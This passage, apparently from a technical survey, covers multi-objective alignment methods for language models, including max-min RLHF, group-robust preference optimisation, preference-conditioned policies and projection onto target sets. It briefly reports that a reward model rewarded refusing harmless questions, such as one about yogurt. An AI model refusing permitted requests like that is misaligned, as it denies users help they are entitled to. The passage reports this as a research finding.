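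Economists have long discussed this problem. Caradonna and Raines (2026) quote Luce and Raiffa's 1957 complaint in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to relate their units. They define utilities as comparable when they share a unit of measurement. Even then, the unit fixes each person's utility only up to an additive constant. That would be enough for a weighted sum, but max-min also requires knowing where each scale starts.

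More detailed feedback solves part of the problem. If each rater makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses produces the same data as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, but an egalitarian rule should treat them differently. In the work that Halpern and colleagues survey, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mix of preferences under certain structural assumptions, and the time a rater takes to choose can indicate how strongly they feel.

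None of this determines where zero lies on the score scale if the feedback depends only on differences in score. A developer who needs a meaningful zero has to collect feedback that defines one, for example by having raters say whether an answer is acceptable. Methods that aim at a target set start from such thresholds of acceptability and include max-min as a limiting case.

### Comparing losses and smoothing the weights

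Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, compare the groups' training losses instead of their rewards. Their method shares the abbreviation GRPO with group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm. For each group g they compute the DPO loss L_g on that group's comparisons, and solve

minimise over π: max over w of Σ_g w_g·L_g(π).

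The DPO loss depends only on score differences, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it. But the groups' losses are still hard to compare. If a group picks one response 60% of the time, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.67 on that pair, compared with 0.33 for a group that picks it 90% of the time. The adversary can therefore put its weight on a group because its members disagree with each other, even though the model can't fit that group's comparisons any better.

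Ramesh and colleagues also add the user's group to the prompt. A flexible enough model could then give each group its own best answers without trading one group's preferences off against another's. In this setting, the max-min rule instead guards against a limited model learning one group's preferences much worse than another's, which can happen when that group supplied less data or has preferences that are harder to learn.

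The algorithm adjusts the weights gradually instead of jumping to the worst-off group. It samples a comparison from a group, multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of the step size times the loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. A correction for group size keeps small groups from losing influence. The policy then takes a gradient step using the sampled group's loss multiplied by its weight. For example, suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.4. If we update both with a step size of 0.5, the first group's weight rises to 56% after one round and, if the losses stay the same, to 92% after ten.

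These gradual updates provably converge if the loss is convex in the trained parameters, bounded and not too steep. The average of the parameters over T steps then has an expected worst-group loss within a constant times 1/√T of the optimum. The conditions hold when developers train only the last layer of the network, but not for full fine-tuning, because the loss of a whole neural network isn't convex in its parameters.

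Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,554 survey questions with answers from people in different countries. They trained Gemma-2B, an open model from Google, on data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated the most popular answer in a country as the preferred response and another answer, drawn at random, as the rejected one. For these tests they replaced the DPO loss with a squared loss. The robust version had a lower loss and a higher accuracy on its worst country than ordinary training did. During training, the weights rose for the two countries whose answers the model had predicted worst at the start.

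In synthetic experiments, correcting only for group size helped when one group had less data, but it did much worse than adversarial weighting when the groups' preferences also differed. When the groups are equal in size and difficulty, adversarial weighting has no significant advantage over ordinary training.

Max-min training can also be too cautious. It favors C, at (0.6, 0.6), over a response at (5, 0.59), even though the second response scores 4.4 points higher on the first objective and only 0.01 lower on the second. Ramesh and colleagues therefore describe a variant that mixes the worst-case loss with the average loss, but the developer must then tune a number again.

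Later work has explored how hard the adversary should press. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that exponential updates of the weights amount to optimising a smooth version of the worst-group objective,

(1/η)·log Σ_i exp(η·v_i),

where v_i is the loss of group i and η sets the sharpness. With m groups, this exceeds the true maximum by at most (log m)/η. For five groups and η = 10 the difference is no more than 0.16. A lower η spreads the weight over more groups and lets the others keep some influence.

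*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) trains models on several reasoning tasks using the other GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization. It reports that a strict worst-task rule can let one task dominate training, and that the exponential step makes this worse. The loss in Group Relative Policy Optimization is also a poor guide to performance, so the method sets the weights from the tasks' actual rewards.

*APPA* (2026) found a similar weakness in federated training, where each group keeps its own data. On GlobalOpinionQA, a plain minimum rule made the groups' alignment scores fairly even, but the lowest score was consistently worse than with adaptive weights. With adaptive weights, the lowest score rose from between 0.66 and 0.72 before training to between about 0.81 and 0.84 across three models. Optimizing the minimum doesn't necessarily produce the highest minimum, because concentrating on one group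 at a time can make training less effective.

The adversary can also choose among users who weight the objectives differently. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, for example, it maintains a distribution over weight vectors.

### Playing the game while the model writes

All the methods so far fix the result during training. Son and colleagues play the game anew for every piece of text, and leave the language model unchanged. For each objective they train a value function, a network that predicts from an unfinished response how much reward the finished one will earn. The model then writes as follows:

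1. It samples several candidate continuations, typically 16 blocks of 16 tokens each.
2. The value functions score every candidate on every objective.
3. An iterative procedure finds the weights that minimise the best achievable payoff, using the candidates to approximate the normalising sum Z_w.
4. The algorithm keeps the candidate with the highest weighted value and returns to step 1.

The weights can therefore change from prompt to prompt and within a response. A policy can't offset harmful answers to some prompts with harmless answers to others, as it could if the game used averages over all prompts. The adversary has a parameter that plays the role of 1/β. High values concentrate the weight on the worst objective, and low values bring the weights close to equal.

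The last step departs from the theory, which calls for a randomised policy. If C's scores are lowered to (0.4, 0.4), as in the earlier discussion of non-convex fronts, the adversary's weights are equal. A and B then each have a weighted value of 0.5 and C has 0.4, so the algorithm keeps A or B, either of which scores zero on one objective.

Son and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A response counted as a win if the lower of its two scores was above that of the unmodified model's response. With reward models as judges, the method beat the alternatives by up to 20% in this worst-case win rate. With GPT-4o as the judge, it won 59.1% of the time, against 57.6% for the same decoding procedure with equal weights and 54.6% for reinforcement learning on an equally weighted reward. The 1.5-point lead over equal weights is small, about one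 standard error for a win rate over about 1,000 prompts.

In a second dataset with five objectives, safety scored lowest. Weighting the objectives equally sacrificed safety to improve the others, while the robust method raised it most. In a third dataset, with up to ten values such as autonomy and compassion, the robust method's worst-case reward fell as the number of objectives grew but stayed above that of equal weighting.

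Finding the adversarial weights adds less than 4.5% to the time that comparable decoding methods take. Those methods are already slow because they generate and score many candidates. Generating 100 tokens took 3.28 seconds, compared with 0.32 for the plain model. Fine-tuning a model on the robust method's responses removed the extra decoding time and still gave a worst-case win rate of 57.9%. *MATO* also treats its changing weights as an adversary, but it limits how far they can move, so it doesn't have to solve the full game at every step.

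### When the worst-off group is also small

MaxMin-RLHF treats minority and majority groups equally when it optimizes the policy, however few comparisons the minority supplies. But the minority's reward model has to learn from those few comparisons, and if it is inaccurate, the algorithm will raise a score that doesn't reflect what the minority prefers.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before MaxMin-RLHF served it roughly as well as the majority. Their remedy, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, lets the groups share part of the reward model. It writes each group's reward weights as

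θ_u = B·w_u.

The method uses everyone's comparisons to learn the matrix B, which describes a few traits that people generally care about, such as correctness. The short list w_u records how much group u cares about each trait, and is separate from the adversary's weights. The method then trains the policy on the same max-min objective as before, with a deduction for uncertainty in the rewards.

If each group has its own reward model, the bound on the estimation error shrinks with the square root of that group's number of comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues give a bound for the shared model that shrinks with the square root of the total across all groups. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, the total is 100 times its own number of comparisons, so the bound is about 10 times tighter. The shared model's bound can't hold for every group without further conditions, because a group that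 supplied no comparisons would leave its w_u undetermined, however many the others supplied.

They also prove that separate models are suboptimal for learning shared traits. According to the theorem, if the two approaches lead to different policies for a group, the policy from separate models falls further short of the group's optimum, by at least a constant minus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. With plenty of data from every group, both approaches can find the same correct rewards and the same policy, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The constant is positive only if every reward model in the permitted class clearly separates the responses to some prompt. The paper's class includes a model that scores everything zero, so the result needs a narrower class.

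Another theorem gives an estimate of how many comparisons are needed to identify the worst-off group. It relies on a lemma that the worst-off group is the one whose own optimal policy is most random. But adding a constant to a group's scores can change which group is worst off without changing any group's optimal policy, so the lemma can't be true unless something else fixes the zero point of each group's scores.

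The experiments show more clearly when sharing helps. In the film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser degree, short. In the other test, a small mathematics model solved school problems from the GSM8K dataset. Both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority wanted brief ones and the minority wanted detailed explanations. The table gives the minority's average score under each method.

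| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Both methods fell considerably short of a max-min policy trained on the true rewards, which scored 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the mathematics. Mukherjee and colleagues report a gain of up to 20% in win rate, which comes from the mathematics test with a 5% minority. In that test, the shared model's answers beat those of the true-reward policy 25.3% of the time, compared with 4.9% for MaxMin-RLHF.

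Sharing traits between the groups' reward models helped on the reviews at every size of minority. On the mathematics problems, it helped when the minority was 10% or less, but separate reward models did better at 15% and 20%. The two groups in the mathematics problems agree on correctness, which makes up only a fifth of each group's score, and want opposite things from the rest of the answer. Once the minority supplies enough comparisons of its own, forcing its reward model to share traits with the majority's can make it less accurate.

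## How can users set the trade-off with a vector of numbers?

Max-min training gives every user the same compromise. If users want different compromises and can say which, a single model can take the trade-off as input. Such a model is called a preference-conditioned policy, written π(y|x,v), where v is the vector of numbers that the user supplies with the prompt x. *One Model for All* (2026) calls the ability to adjust the trade-off this way "controllability" and reserves "alignment" for training towards one preference that stays fixed afterwards.

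### Training a model to read the vector

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call their version Directional Preference Alignment (DPA) in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*. DPA starts with a reward model that learns from ratings instead of comparisons. Each pair of prompt x and response y in the data has a list r(x,y) of ratings, and the reward model r̃ minimises the average squared error ‖r̃(x,y) − r(x,y)‖².

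The ratings come from two datasets. In *HelpSteer* (2023), people rated 37,000 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues rescale all the ratings to run from 0 to 100. Ratings have a zero and a unit, which comparisons lack, but both come from whatever scale the raters used.

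DPA then works with two objectives, helpfulness and verbosity. The user's preference is a unit vector v = (v₁, v₂), meaning that v₁² + v₂² = 1, and the reward is

v·r = v₁·(helpfulness) + v₂·(verbosity).

A user can request shorter answers by making v₂ negative. Suppose a long answer scores 70 on helpfulness and 60 on verbosity, and a short one scores 60 and 30. With v = (0.8, −0.6), the long answer gets 56 − 36 = 20 and the short one gets 48 − 18 = 30, so the short answer ranks higher. With v = (1, 0), they get 70 and 60, so the long answer ranks higher. The two scores are equal when 10v₁ + 30v₂ = 0, which is when v points about 18° below the helpfulness axis.

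This is linear scalarisation in different notation. If we score brevity as 100 minus verbosity, then v = (0.8, −0.6) gives the same ranking of responses as weights of 0.57 on helpfulness and 0.43 on brevity.

Training repeats four steps:

1. For each prompt, sample five vectors and write each one into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text. For (0.8, −0.6), the system prompt tells the model to maximise "helpfulness*80 + verbosity*-60".
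2. Generate 16 responses for each vector with the current model.
3. Score the responses with the reward model, keep the one with the highest v·r, and discard the other 15.
4. Fine-tune on the kept responses, with their vectors still in the system prompt, using ordinary next-word prediction.

Rejection sampling means generating many responses and training on the best. Wang and colleagues ran four rounds of it, alternating between two halves of the UltraFeedback prompts so that the model never generated responses to prompts it had just trained on. Each round restarted from the same supervised model and took about 60 GPU hours. About 15% of the training data was original UltraFeedback responses, included to keep the model from forgetting what it already knew.

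This procedure has no KL penalty. The sampling limits how far the policy can move, because picking the best of 16 responses can make any response at most 16 times as likely, but this limit grows by a factor of 16 with every round. Only the direction of v matters, since doubling v doesn't change the ranking of responses. If there were a KL penalty, doubling v would have the same effect as halving the penalty's weight β.

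### The direction as a distance

Wang and colleagues don't present DPA as a distance method, but we can read it as one. Choose a threshold c and call a reward vector z acceptable if v·z ≥ c. The acceptable vectors fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and v points straight into it. A response with v·r below c lies at a distance of exactly

c − v·r

from that half-space.

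This holds because v·(z − r) is at least c − v·r for any acceptable z. Since v has length 1, v·(z − r) is at most the length of z − r, so z is at least c − v·r away from r. The point r + (c − v·r)v is acceptable and lies exactly that far away, so no acceptable point is nearer.

With v = (0.8, −0.6) and c = 50, the long answer is 30 away from the half-space, and its nearest acceptable point is (94, 42). The short answer is 20 away, and its nearest point is (76, 18). Maximising v·r therefore minimises the distance, as long as no response has reached the threshold. Past the threshold the two goals differ, because every acceptable response has distance zero while DPA still maximises v·r. Here, setting c to 80 or more removes the difference, because v·r can't exceed 80, its value for a response with perfect helpfulness and no verbosity.

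Because the boundary is flat, the shortest path to it from any response runs along v. If the boundary were curved, the direction of the shortest path would depend on the starting point, so no fixed v could describe it.

### Directions instead of targets

A user could also specify the scores they want. In *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), developers train one model to predict ratings, use it to annotate a dataset, and fine-tune the language model to produce each response given the prompt and that response's ratings. The user then enters the desired ratings, such as 10 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity.

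Wang and colleagues object that a user may request a combination of ratings that no response can achieve. For example, perhaps no summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in a handful of words can be as helpful as requested. The model has then never seen that combination for such a prompt, so its output is unpredictable. *HelpSteer2* (2024) adds that the original SteerLM training doesn't enforce the requested ratings even when they are achievable. SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses and trains the model towards those that better match the request. This should help the model meet the requested ratings, but only when some response can achieve them.

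A direction doesn't have this problem, because some response always has the highest v·r. But it doesn't let the user control levels. The vector (0.8, −0.6) may produce a long answer to one prompt and a short one to another, and no vector guarantees an answer of under 100 words.

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas. Its model takes target scores as input, as SteerLM does, but a formula computes the targets from the user's preferences. The method needed about 10% of the GPU hours of multi-objective reinforcement learning. The formula depends on the range of each reward, so a poor estimate of that range can produce a poor target.

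DPA also needs only one stored model, whereas rewarded soups need one for each objective.

### Results on Mistral-7B

Wang and colleagues started from the supervised checkpoint of Zephyr-β, a chat model built on Mistral-7B. They compared DPA with that checkpoint, Zephyr-β itself (trained with DPO on UltraFeedback), and a SteerLM model trained from the same checkpoint.

The training vectors covered only the part of the circle between −45° and 0°, with angles distributed uniformly from (0.71, −0.71), which weighs brevity as heavily as helpfulness, to (1, 0), which ignores length. Wang and colleagues saw no need to reward verbosity because helpful answers tend to be long anyway. Because of this limited range, Wang's model card advises users not to set the helpfulness weight below 71 out of 100.

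Users do need to choose a trade-off between helpfulness and brevity. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) counted how often two HelpSteer ratings ranked a pair of responses in opposite orders. This happened on 77% of pairs for helpfulness and brevity, but on only 3% for helpfulness and correctness. When they trained models with MODPO, which extends DPO to weighted sums, both helpfulness and correctness improved at every weight they tried, so one model would have been enough for all users.

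The main test of DPA used 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts and ten directions. In average helpfulness and verbosity, DPA's front dominated the supervised model, DPO and SteerLM from the first round on, and each later round's front dominated the previous one.

Two features of the test favour DPA. The same reward model selected DPA's training data and scored the outputs. SteerLM had to aim for the highest helpfulness in the data at each level of verbosity, which may have been unattainable for many prompts. The comparison therefore shows a weakness of SteerLM, but not how well it performs with realistic targets.

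AlpacaEval 2.0 used a different judge, GPT-4-turbo, which compared each model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. DPA again did better than SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4-turbo score answers differently, so a model can fit one closely without scoring well with the other. The benefit of DPA over DPO is therefore control over length, with little evidence that its answers are better.

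DPA also inherits the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model fails to detect harmful content, rejection sampling can select it and fine-tuning will then train the model to produce it. When Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on UltraFeedback, the models scored worse than the starting model on honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, as if these conflicted with helpfulness. Much of this apparent conflict came from the way the models generated text, because they wrote up to about 970 words and repeated themselves. When the researchers blocked repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, which is more than the 0.07 that training had added to correctness in their best case on HelpSteer.

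### Which vectors should the model train on?

A model may follow vectors similar to those it was trained on but handle others badly. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the released DPA model on angles from 10° to 45° in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*. These vectors reward verbosity and lie outside the trained range, according to their formula, v = (cos θ, sin θ).

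They compared two ways of generating five responses. One used the requested vector for all five, while the other used five different vectors within 30° of it. Both kept the response with the highest v·r for the requested vector. On UltraFeedback prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred the result from the neighbouring vectors 55% of the time when the requested vector was at 10° and 69% of the time when it was at 45°.

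Mao and colleagues attribute the trend to distance from the training vectors. This can't be the whole explanation, because an instruction-tuned Mistral model that had never been trained on vectors showed a steeper rise on another set of prompts, from 52% to 94%. Varying the vector may produce a more diverse set of responses to choose from.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026) makes the choice of vectors part of the training. Its model receives the weights in words, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and training draws them from a Dirichlet distribution with one positive parameter α_i per objective. When every α_i equals 1, all weight vectors are equally likely. Larger values make balanced weights more likely, while smaller values shift the distribution towards the extremes.

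No fixed setting worked everywhere. Of three that the researchers tried, α = (5, 5) was the best for harmlessness against helpfulness and the worst for humour against helpfulness. They therefore let an adversary adjust α during training:

maximise over π, minimise over α: E[w·J(π, w)], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α).

J(π, w) is the vector of average rewards that the policy π earns when given the weights w. In MaxMin-RLHF, the policy isn't given the adversary's weights, so it has to learn a single compromise. Here, the policy receives the weights as input, and the adversary only chooses which weight vectors it trains on most often. Limits on α keep the adversary from concentrating all the training on the worst-performing vector and switching abruptly whenever a different one becomes the worst.

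Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw eight weight vectors, generate a response for each, and score the responses on every objective.
2. Replace each reward with a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how it compares with the rest of the batch on that objective, and combine these numbers using the weights.
3. Multiply each α_i by exp(−η·g_i), where g_i estimates how the combined score would change if α_i increased. The distribution then shifts towards vectors with low scores.
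4. Draw weights from the new distribution for 64 prompts, and update the policy with PPO on the ordinary weighted reward.

Step 2 uses only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to one objective doesn't distort the adversary's choice the way it distorted the max-min rule's. The paper acknowledges that this makes the update a heuristic rather than an exact gradient of the stated objective.

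However, the weighted reward can be low even when the model has nothing left to learn. In the A/B/C example, a perfect policy earns 1 by choosing A or B when all the weight is on one objective, but only 0.6 by choosing C when the weights are equal. An adversary looking for low rewards would keep choosing balanced weights even after the model had learned the best response to them. Measuring the shortfall from the best attainable reward would solve this, but the developer would first have to know the best reward for every vector.

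The researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B and tested two-objective trade-offs at eleven weight vectors. The table shows the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. Hypervolume is the area of reward vectors that a method's results dominate, measured from a common reference point. The next column gives the weighted reward at the weight vector where each method performed worst. Bone Soups is a variant of rewarded soups whose experts train on mixtures of rewards, and Panacea puts the preference weights into the model's parameters.

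| Method | Hypervolume | Lowest weighted reward | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial distribution | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.12 |

The lead was larger for humour against helpfulness, with a hypervolume of 8.87 compared with 6.98 for Bone Soups. Training a separate model for each of the eleven vectors took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 per model, so the conditioned model took roughly as many GPU hours as one of them. This reduction comes from training only one model and would remain without the adversary. The comparison with fixed distributions isolates the adversary's effect, which was a modest improvement for harmlessness against helpfulness and a much larger one for humour against helpfulness.

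The method had little effect on summarisation, where the objectives were the quality of a summary and its faithfulness to the original post. Its hypervolume was 1.478, about the same as Bone Soups' 1.470, and its worst result across the vectors was poorer. The two reward models ranked pairs of responses the same way 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the objectives had little systematic conflict for the weights to control.

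The researchers also rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models that none of the methods had used in training. Their method stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. The rescoring also showed that one of the training reward models wrongly rewarded policies for refusing harmless questions in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt.

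### Does the model follow the numbers?

Writing weights into the prompt doesn't ensure that they change the answer much. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, compared prompts with a method that changes the model's parameters directly. They give each objective an adapter, a small trainable addition to the network, and compute each layer's parameters as

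W(w) = W₀ + s·Σ_i w_i·B_i·A_i.

W₀ is the frozen original layer, B_i·A_i is the adapter for objective i, and s is a constant. During training, the same weights w mix the adapters and combine the rewards.

On Qwen3.5-9B, moving the weight from harmlessness to helpfulness changed the average helpfulness score by up to 1.93 with mixed adapters and by only 0.30 with weights in the prompt. Both methods trained on 32,000 responses. The adapters need the same weights for the mixture and the reward during training. When the researchers fixed either set of weights, the range in helpfulness shrank to less than 0.14.

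They also counted reversals, cases where an objective's score falls when its weight rises. With two objectives and no KL penalty, a policy that maximised every weighted sum exactly would never produce a reversal, so reversals are a sign of imperfect training. Across eleven settings, the adapters produced one reversal and the prompts five.

These results seem to conflict with *Which Preferences to Train On?*, where weights in the prompt worked better than Panacea's weights in the parameters. Each team adapted rival methods to its own training setup, and neither tested the other's method. The October paper reports that another prompt-based method barely responded to the weights when the researchers rebuilt it on LLaMA-2-7B, though its developers had obtained a wide front with a larger model and longer training. So how well prompts work seems to depend heavily on the model and the training.

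A model that follows the numbers also lets users lower the setting for harmlessness. Karouzos and Aletras recommend that developers test the available settings for harmful outputs before release and restrict them where necessary.

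## How does projection onto a target set choose the weights?

A direction such as (0.8, −0.6) specifies which way a model should move but not how far. A developer may care more about making answers harmless enough and brief enough than about improving them beyond those levels. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) gives some evidence that such thresholds are realistic. The researchers generated 20 responses to each safety prompt, scored them with a harmlessness reward model, and had GPT-4 decide which ones were harmless. GPT-4 often accepted responses that scored above about −12, so raising their scores further brought little benefit.

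Xiong and Singh start from the same idea but apply it to a policy's average rewards. The developer specifies a set of acceptable reward vectors, and an iterative procedure finds the weights that bring the policy as close to that set as possible. They call the method Multi-Objective Projection Optimization, or MOPO. An unrelated method has the same acronym, so calling this one "projection MOPO" avoids confusion.

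### Power means and target sets

The target set depends on a formula for combining scores, the weighted p-mean. For a reward vector z with m positive entries, it is

M_p(z) = (α₁·z₁^p + … + α_m·z_m^p)^(1/p).

The weights α₁, …, α_m are positive and add up to 1, and p can be any number up to 1. With p = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. It approaches a weighted geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the smallest entry as p falls towards −∞. Lowering p therefore makes it harder for a high score on one objective to compensate for a low score on another. The table compares two reward vectors, with equal weights.

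| p | Mean of (0.9, 0.3) | Mean of (0.55, 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| −1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| −∞ | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The uneven vector ranks higher at p = 1 but lower at p = 0 and below. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that this family contains three well-known measures of social welfare: the utilitarian average at p = 1, Nash welfare at p = 0 and the egalitarian minimum at p = −∞.

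The developer chooses α, p and a threshold c. The target set W contains every vector z with M_p(z) ≥ c. Because p is at most 1, W is convex, so any mixture of two acceptable vectors is also acceptable. This would fail for p = 2, where (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a mean of 0.71 but their midpoint has a mean of only 0.5.

Training then has the goal

minimise over π: dist(V(π), W),

where V(π) is the vector of average rewards that the policy π earns, with the KL penalty subtracted from every entry, and dist is the ordinary straight-line distance to the nearest point of W.

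When p = 1, W is a half-space, so minimising the distance to W means maximising the weighted sum with weights α until that sum reaches c. DPA also maximises a weighted sum, using its directions as the weights.

With p = −∞, W contains the vectors whose entries are all at least c. If objective i falls short of c by s_i, the distance is

√(s₁² + … + s_m²),

with s_i = 0 for any objective that has reached c. This is close to the max-min goal but not identical, because max-min training looks only at the largest shortfall. Xiong and Singh's Theorem 3.3 bounds the difference between the two goals. We can see its size by comparing the two measures. The straight-line distance is never less than the largest shortfall, and never more than √m times as much. So if the max-min policy has a largest shortfall of s, the largest shortfall of the nearest policy is at most √m·s. For two objectives that is 1.41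 times the smallest possible value.

The difference can be an advantage. In the earlier choice between C, at (0.6, 0.6), and a response at (5, 0.59), max-min training always picks C. If c is 0.7, the policy nearest to the target set gives the second response about 2.3% of the time. This raises the first objective from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers the second by only 0.0002.

A developer who wants exact max-min behaviour can measure distance by the largest shortfall instead. That is a form of Tchebycheff scalarisation, which *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* lists among the current ways to combine rewards.

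### Average rewards and individual responses

Projection MOPO averages the rewards first and then applies the p-mean. The opposite order computes a p-mean for each response and then averages the results. *AETDICE* (2026) explains that the two orders lead to different optimal policies when the formula is non-linear.

Averaging rewards before combining them with a p-mean can give a very different result from averaging afterwards. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between response A, with reward vector (1, 0), and response B, with reward vector (0, 1). Its average reward vector is (0.5, 0.5), so the minimum of the averages is 0.5. But each response has a minimum reward of 0, so the average of the minimums is 0. The two orders give the same result when p = 1. For any lower p, the p-mean of the averages is at least as high as the average of the p-means.

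*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends averaging outcomes before scoring them when a user benefits from many runs of a policy, and scoring each outcome before averaging when the user depends on a single run. Someone who asks a chatbot one medical question depends on a single run, so a target for average harmlessness doesn't guarantee that their answer will be harmless. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues call it "safety compensation" when a model satisfies a safety constraint only on average.

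*RVPO* (2026) first combines each response's rewards into one score using a soft minimum, with a coefficient that moves the score between the mean and the minimum. The researchers trained models on medical conversations from HealthBench, where a language model graded each answer on 5 to 17 criteria. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the mean of the rewards scored 43.1% for communication quality but only 12.3% for completeness. RVPO improved the HealthBench scores in experiments with five random seeds at each model size.

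Scoring each response first is also simpler in one respect, because every response then has a single reward, M_p(r(x,y)), and the closed-form solution for a single reward applies directly. But the developer needs the reward models during training and has to train again after any change to p or α. Xiong and Singh make this objection to the one earlier method that used non-linear aggregation. When the formula is applied to averages, no single response has its own score, because the value of improving one objective depends on how the policy performs everywhere else. Projection MOPO handles this by solving a series of weighted-sum problems.

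### How the loop finds the weights

The procedure follows Yu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL*, who developed it for games with several objectives. It starts with any policy and repeats four steps:

1. Average the reward vectors of all the policies found so far.
2. Project the average onto the target set, which means finding the acceptable vector nearest to it.
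3. Subtract the average from that nearest vector, and rescale the result so that its entries add up to 1. These are the new weights.
4. Find the policy that maximises the weighted sum of rewards, less the usual KL penalty, and add it to the collection.

After T rounds, the developer has T policies. The final policy picks one of them at random for each response, so without the KL penalty its reward vector is the running average of theirs. With the penalty, it does at least as well as the average, because the mixture's divergence from the reference policy is never larger than the average divergence of the T policies.

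The weights can't be negative. Raising a score never makes an acceptable vector unacceptable, so the nearest acceptable vector is at least as high as the average on every objective.

Take the responses A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (0.6, 0.6), with a target of at least 0.7 on both objectives, no KL penalty, and A as the starting policy:

| Round | Policy added | Running average | Nearest acceptable vector | Next weights | Distance |
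|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0) | (1, 0.7) | (0, 1) | 0.700 |
| 2 | B | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.283 |
| 3 | C | (0.533, 0.533) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.236 |
| 10 | C | (0.58, 0.58) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.170 |
| 100 | C | (0.598, 0.598) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.144 |

Response A already meets the target on the first objective, so all the weight goes to the second, and the loop selects B. The average of A and B falls short by the same amount on both objectives, so the weights become equal and the loop selects C. Every later round adds another copy of C. The average tends to (0.6, 0.6), which is 0.141 from the target set. No mixture of the three responses comes closer, so the loop has found the best policy even though no mixture can reach the target.

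A lower p turns the weights more sharply towards the objective that lags behind. At a smooth point of the boundary, the weights are proportional to

α_i·z_i^(p−1),

where z is the nearest acceptable vector. With p = 1 this is simply α_i. With p below 1, a smaller z_i gives a larger weight. Suppose that the average is at A, α is (0.5, 0.5) and c is 0.7. The next weights are then (0.5, 0.5) for p = 1, about (0.27, 0.73) for p = 0, and (0, 1) for p = −∞. Equal weights select C, and the other two pairs select B.

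*APPA* also shifts weight towards groups that have fared poorly in training so far. It passes the groups' past alignment scores through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights, so every group keeps some influence on each update. Projection, by contrast, can give an objective no weight once the average has met its target, as happened to the first objective after round 1.

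### Why the average approaches the target

The mathematician David Blackwell studied a repeated game with vector payoffs in 1956. One player wants the average payoff to end up in a target set, and an opponent tries to prevent this. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) states the condition for the player to succeed: for every half-space that just contains the target set, the player must have an action that guarantees a payoff in that half-space. Language-model training has no such opponent, so the condition only requires that some mixture of policies reaches the target.

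The proof tracks how far one round can move the average. Let V̄_t be the average after t rounds, Π_t the acceptable vector nearest to it, and d_t the distance between the two. Because the target set is convex, all of it lies on or beyond the flat boundary that passes through Π_t at right angles to the line from V̄_t to Π_t.

If some policy has an acceptable reward vector, that vector lies on the far side too. The policy chosen in the next round has the highest weighted sum in this direction, so its reward vector V_{t+1} must reach at least as far. The new average is

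V̄_{t+1} = (t·V̄_t + V_{t+1})/(t + 1),

and its distance from the target set can't exceed its distance from Π_t. Therefore

(t+1)²·d_{t+1}² ≤ ‖t·(V̄_t − Π_t) + (V_{t+1} − Π_t)‖² ≤ t²·d_t² + R²,

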